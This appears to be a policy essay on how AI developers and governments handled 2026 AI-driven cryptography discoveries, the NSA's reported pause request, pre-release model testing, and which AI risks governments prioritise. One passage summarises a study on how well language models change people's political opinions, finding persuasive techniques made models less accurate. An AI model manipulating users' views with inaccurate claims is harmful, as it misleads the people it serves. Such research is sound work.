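Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without the right key. In 2026 at least three developers told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. The developers hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

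On 2 December the NSA made part of this public. It said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). It urged organisations to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

The next day the New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had gone further in private. Weeks earlier, the sources said, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises this and related reports, including one from the Financial Times that the findings didn't compromise RSA-2048, a standard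 that protects websites, online banking and email.

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worried China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress. The labs are responsible for their own security, and a discovery kept in a San Francisco office is still dangerous if somebody can copy it. Replacing the world's encryption will take years, so there's a decent case for not looking for more weaknesses until the replacement is further along.

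The companies argued the opposite in the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses had always been there and that finding them early "gives defenders time to act". They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

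The developers had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not announce a pause, but they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than their previous target.

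Which side is right depends largely on how far behind other countries are. If a Chinese laboratory is six months behind, a pause in California would give defenders a little more time at most, and they wouldn't know what to repair. If the Californian work is years ahead, theft is the main danger and the NSA's caution makes more sense. Outsiders can't tell which is true. A complete pause would also be hard to reconcile with the June order, under which the NSA is supposed to find out how good new models are at cyberattacks.

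It's unclear what happened to the request. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the labs to pause and that some may not have done so. Faisal cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI systems on problems that could break cryptography. That looks like partial compliance, but OpenAI may have acted on its own. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The joint statement neither confirmed nor denied the request.

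The government and the companies consulted closely about what to disclose and when, and issued coordinated statements on 5 December. But according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also reminded the companies that they had committed in the White House accord to act responsibly. Officials can use such a pledge to press companies even if it has no legal force.

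The NSA has its own conflict of interest. It protects American systems, but it also breaks foreign codes, and an unknown weakness is most useful to a spy if nobody repairs it. A small research team that reports to the NSA could serve either purpose. In this case the agency warned the public fairly quickly, which counts in its favour. By VandeHei's account, the warning came sooner than even the companies expected.

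VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, the government can already delay releases, though neither the testing agreements nor the June order gives it that power. VandeHei thinks the cooperation over encryption was smart and proactive, and it may have been. But a company can't easily appeal a decision that the government doesn't officially acknowledge, and the public can't check whether the reason was a real danger or a contract dispute.

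### Which risks count

Governments also choose which risks to work on. In February 2025, Britain dropped social harms such as bias and misinformation from its institute's remit. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. On the same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services.

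In the ministry's 2024 poll, people in Taiwan put deception and labelling first. The ministry chose the poll's subject, so the result doesn't show that people feared fake videos more than biological weapons. But the Americans in OpenAI's 2023 survey could add their own statements, and they put overreliance on AI first. People seem to worry a lot about what AI is already doing around them.

Governments and developers prefer to work on weapons risks because they agree on what a bad result looks like. No legitimate customer wants help making nerve gas, for example. The government also often has secret knowledge that the developer needs. And the fix may be a filter that ordinary users never notice, or a quick repair like the one OpenAI made to ChatGPT agent.

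A remedy for deception or dependence is more likely to change the product or cost someone money. Suspending an advertiser reduces a platform's revenue. A chatbot that discourages emotional reliance may lose some of its most devoted users. Joint liability makes the company pay for a victim's losses, and no technical team at a testing institute can negotiate that.

The Great American AI Act, the long draft that the FRONTIER Act came from, divided the subject in a similar way. It would have set federal rules for developers of frontier models but left laws on companion and commercial chatbots to the states, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

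A good deal of evidence weighs against this explanation, though. Changing a product to reduce a present harm can require little sacrifice. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution reduced a model's bias with almost no loss of ability, and companies readily accepted provenance signatures, which are mainly meant to deal with deception.

Government researchers can also study present harms with the methods they use for other risks. Staff at the British institute helped to write *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which tested how well 19 language models could change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This subject is very close to misinformation, and the institute published the study after its remit changed.

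The worst quarrels of 2026 were about security, including the one over the June ban on Fable and Mythos, which hurt Anthropic far more than a label would have.

Whether developers cooperate therefore depends more on what a fix costs and who decides on it than on the type of risk. They cooperate readily when a fix is cheap and they control its timing, which happens more often with security flaws than with scam advertisements. They tend to resist expensive fixes, whether the problem is hacking or fraud.

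Bias and misinformation are also politically divisive, and a government that tells a company how its chatbot should talk about an election will be accused of censorship. When Britain announced the new remit, it said the institute wouldn't focus on freedom of speech either. Ministers may have dropped bias and misinformation mainly to avoid that argument, without any pressure from developers.

Taiwan's later experience supports the point about cost. The big platforms now help the digital ministry fight fraud, which is a present harm, but only under a law that makes it expensive for them to refuse.
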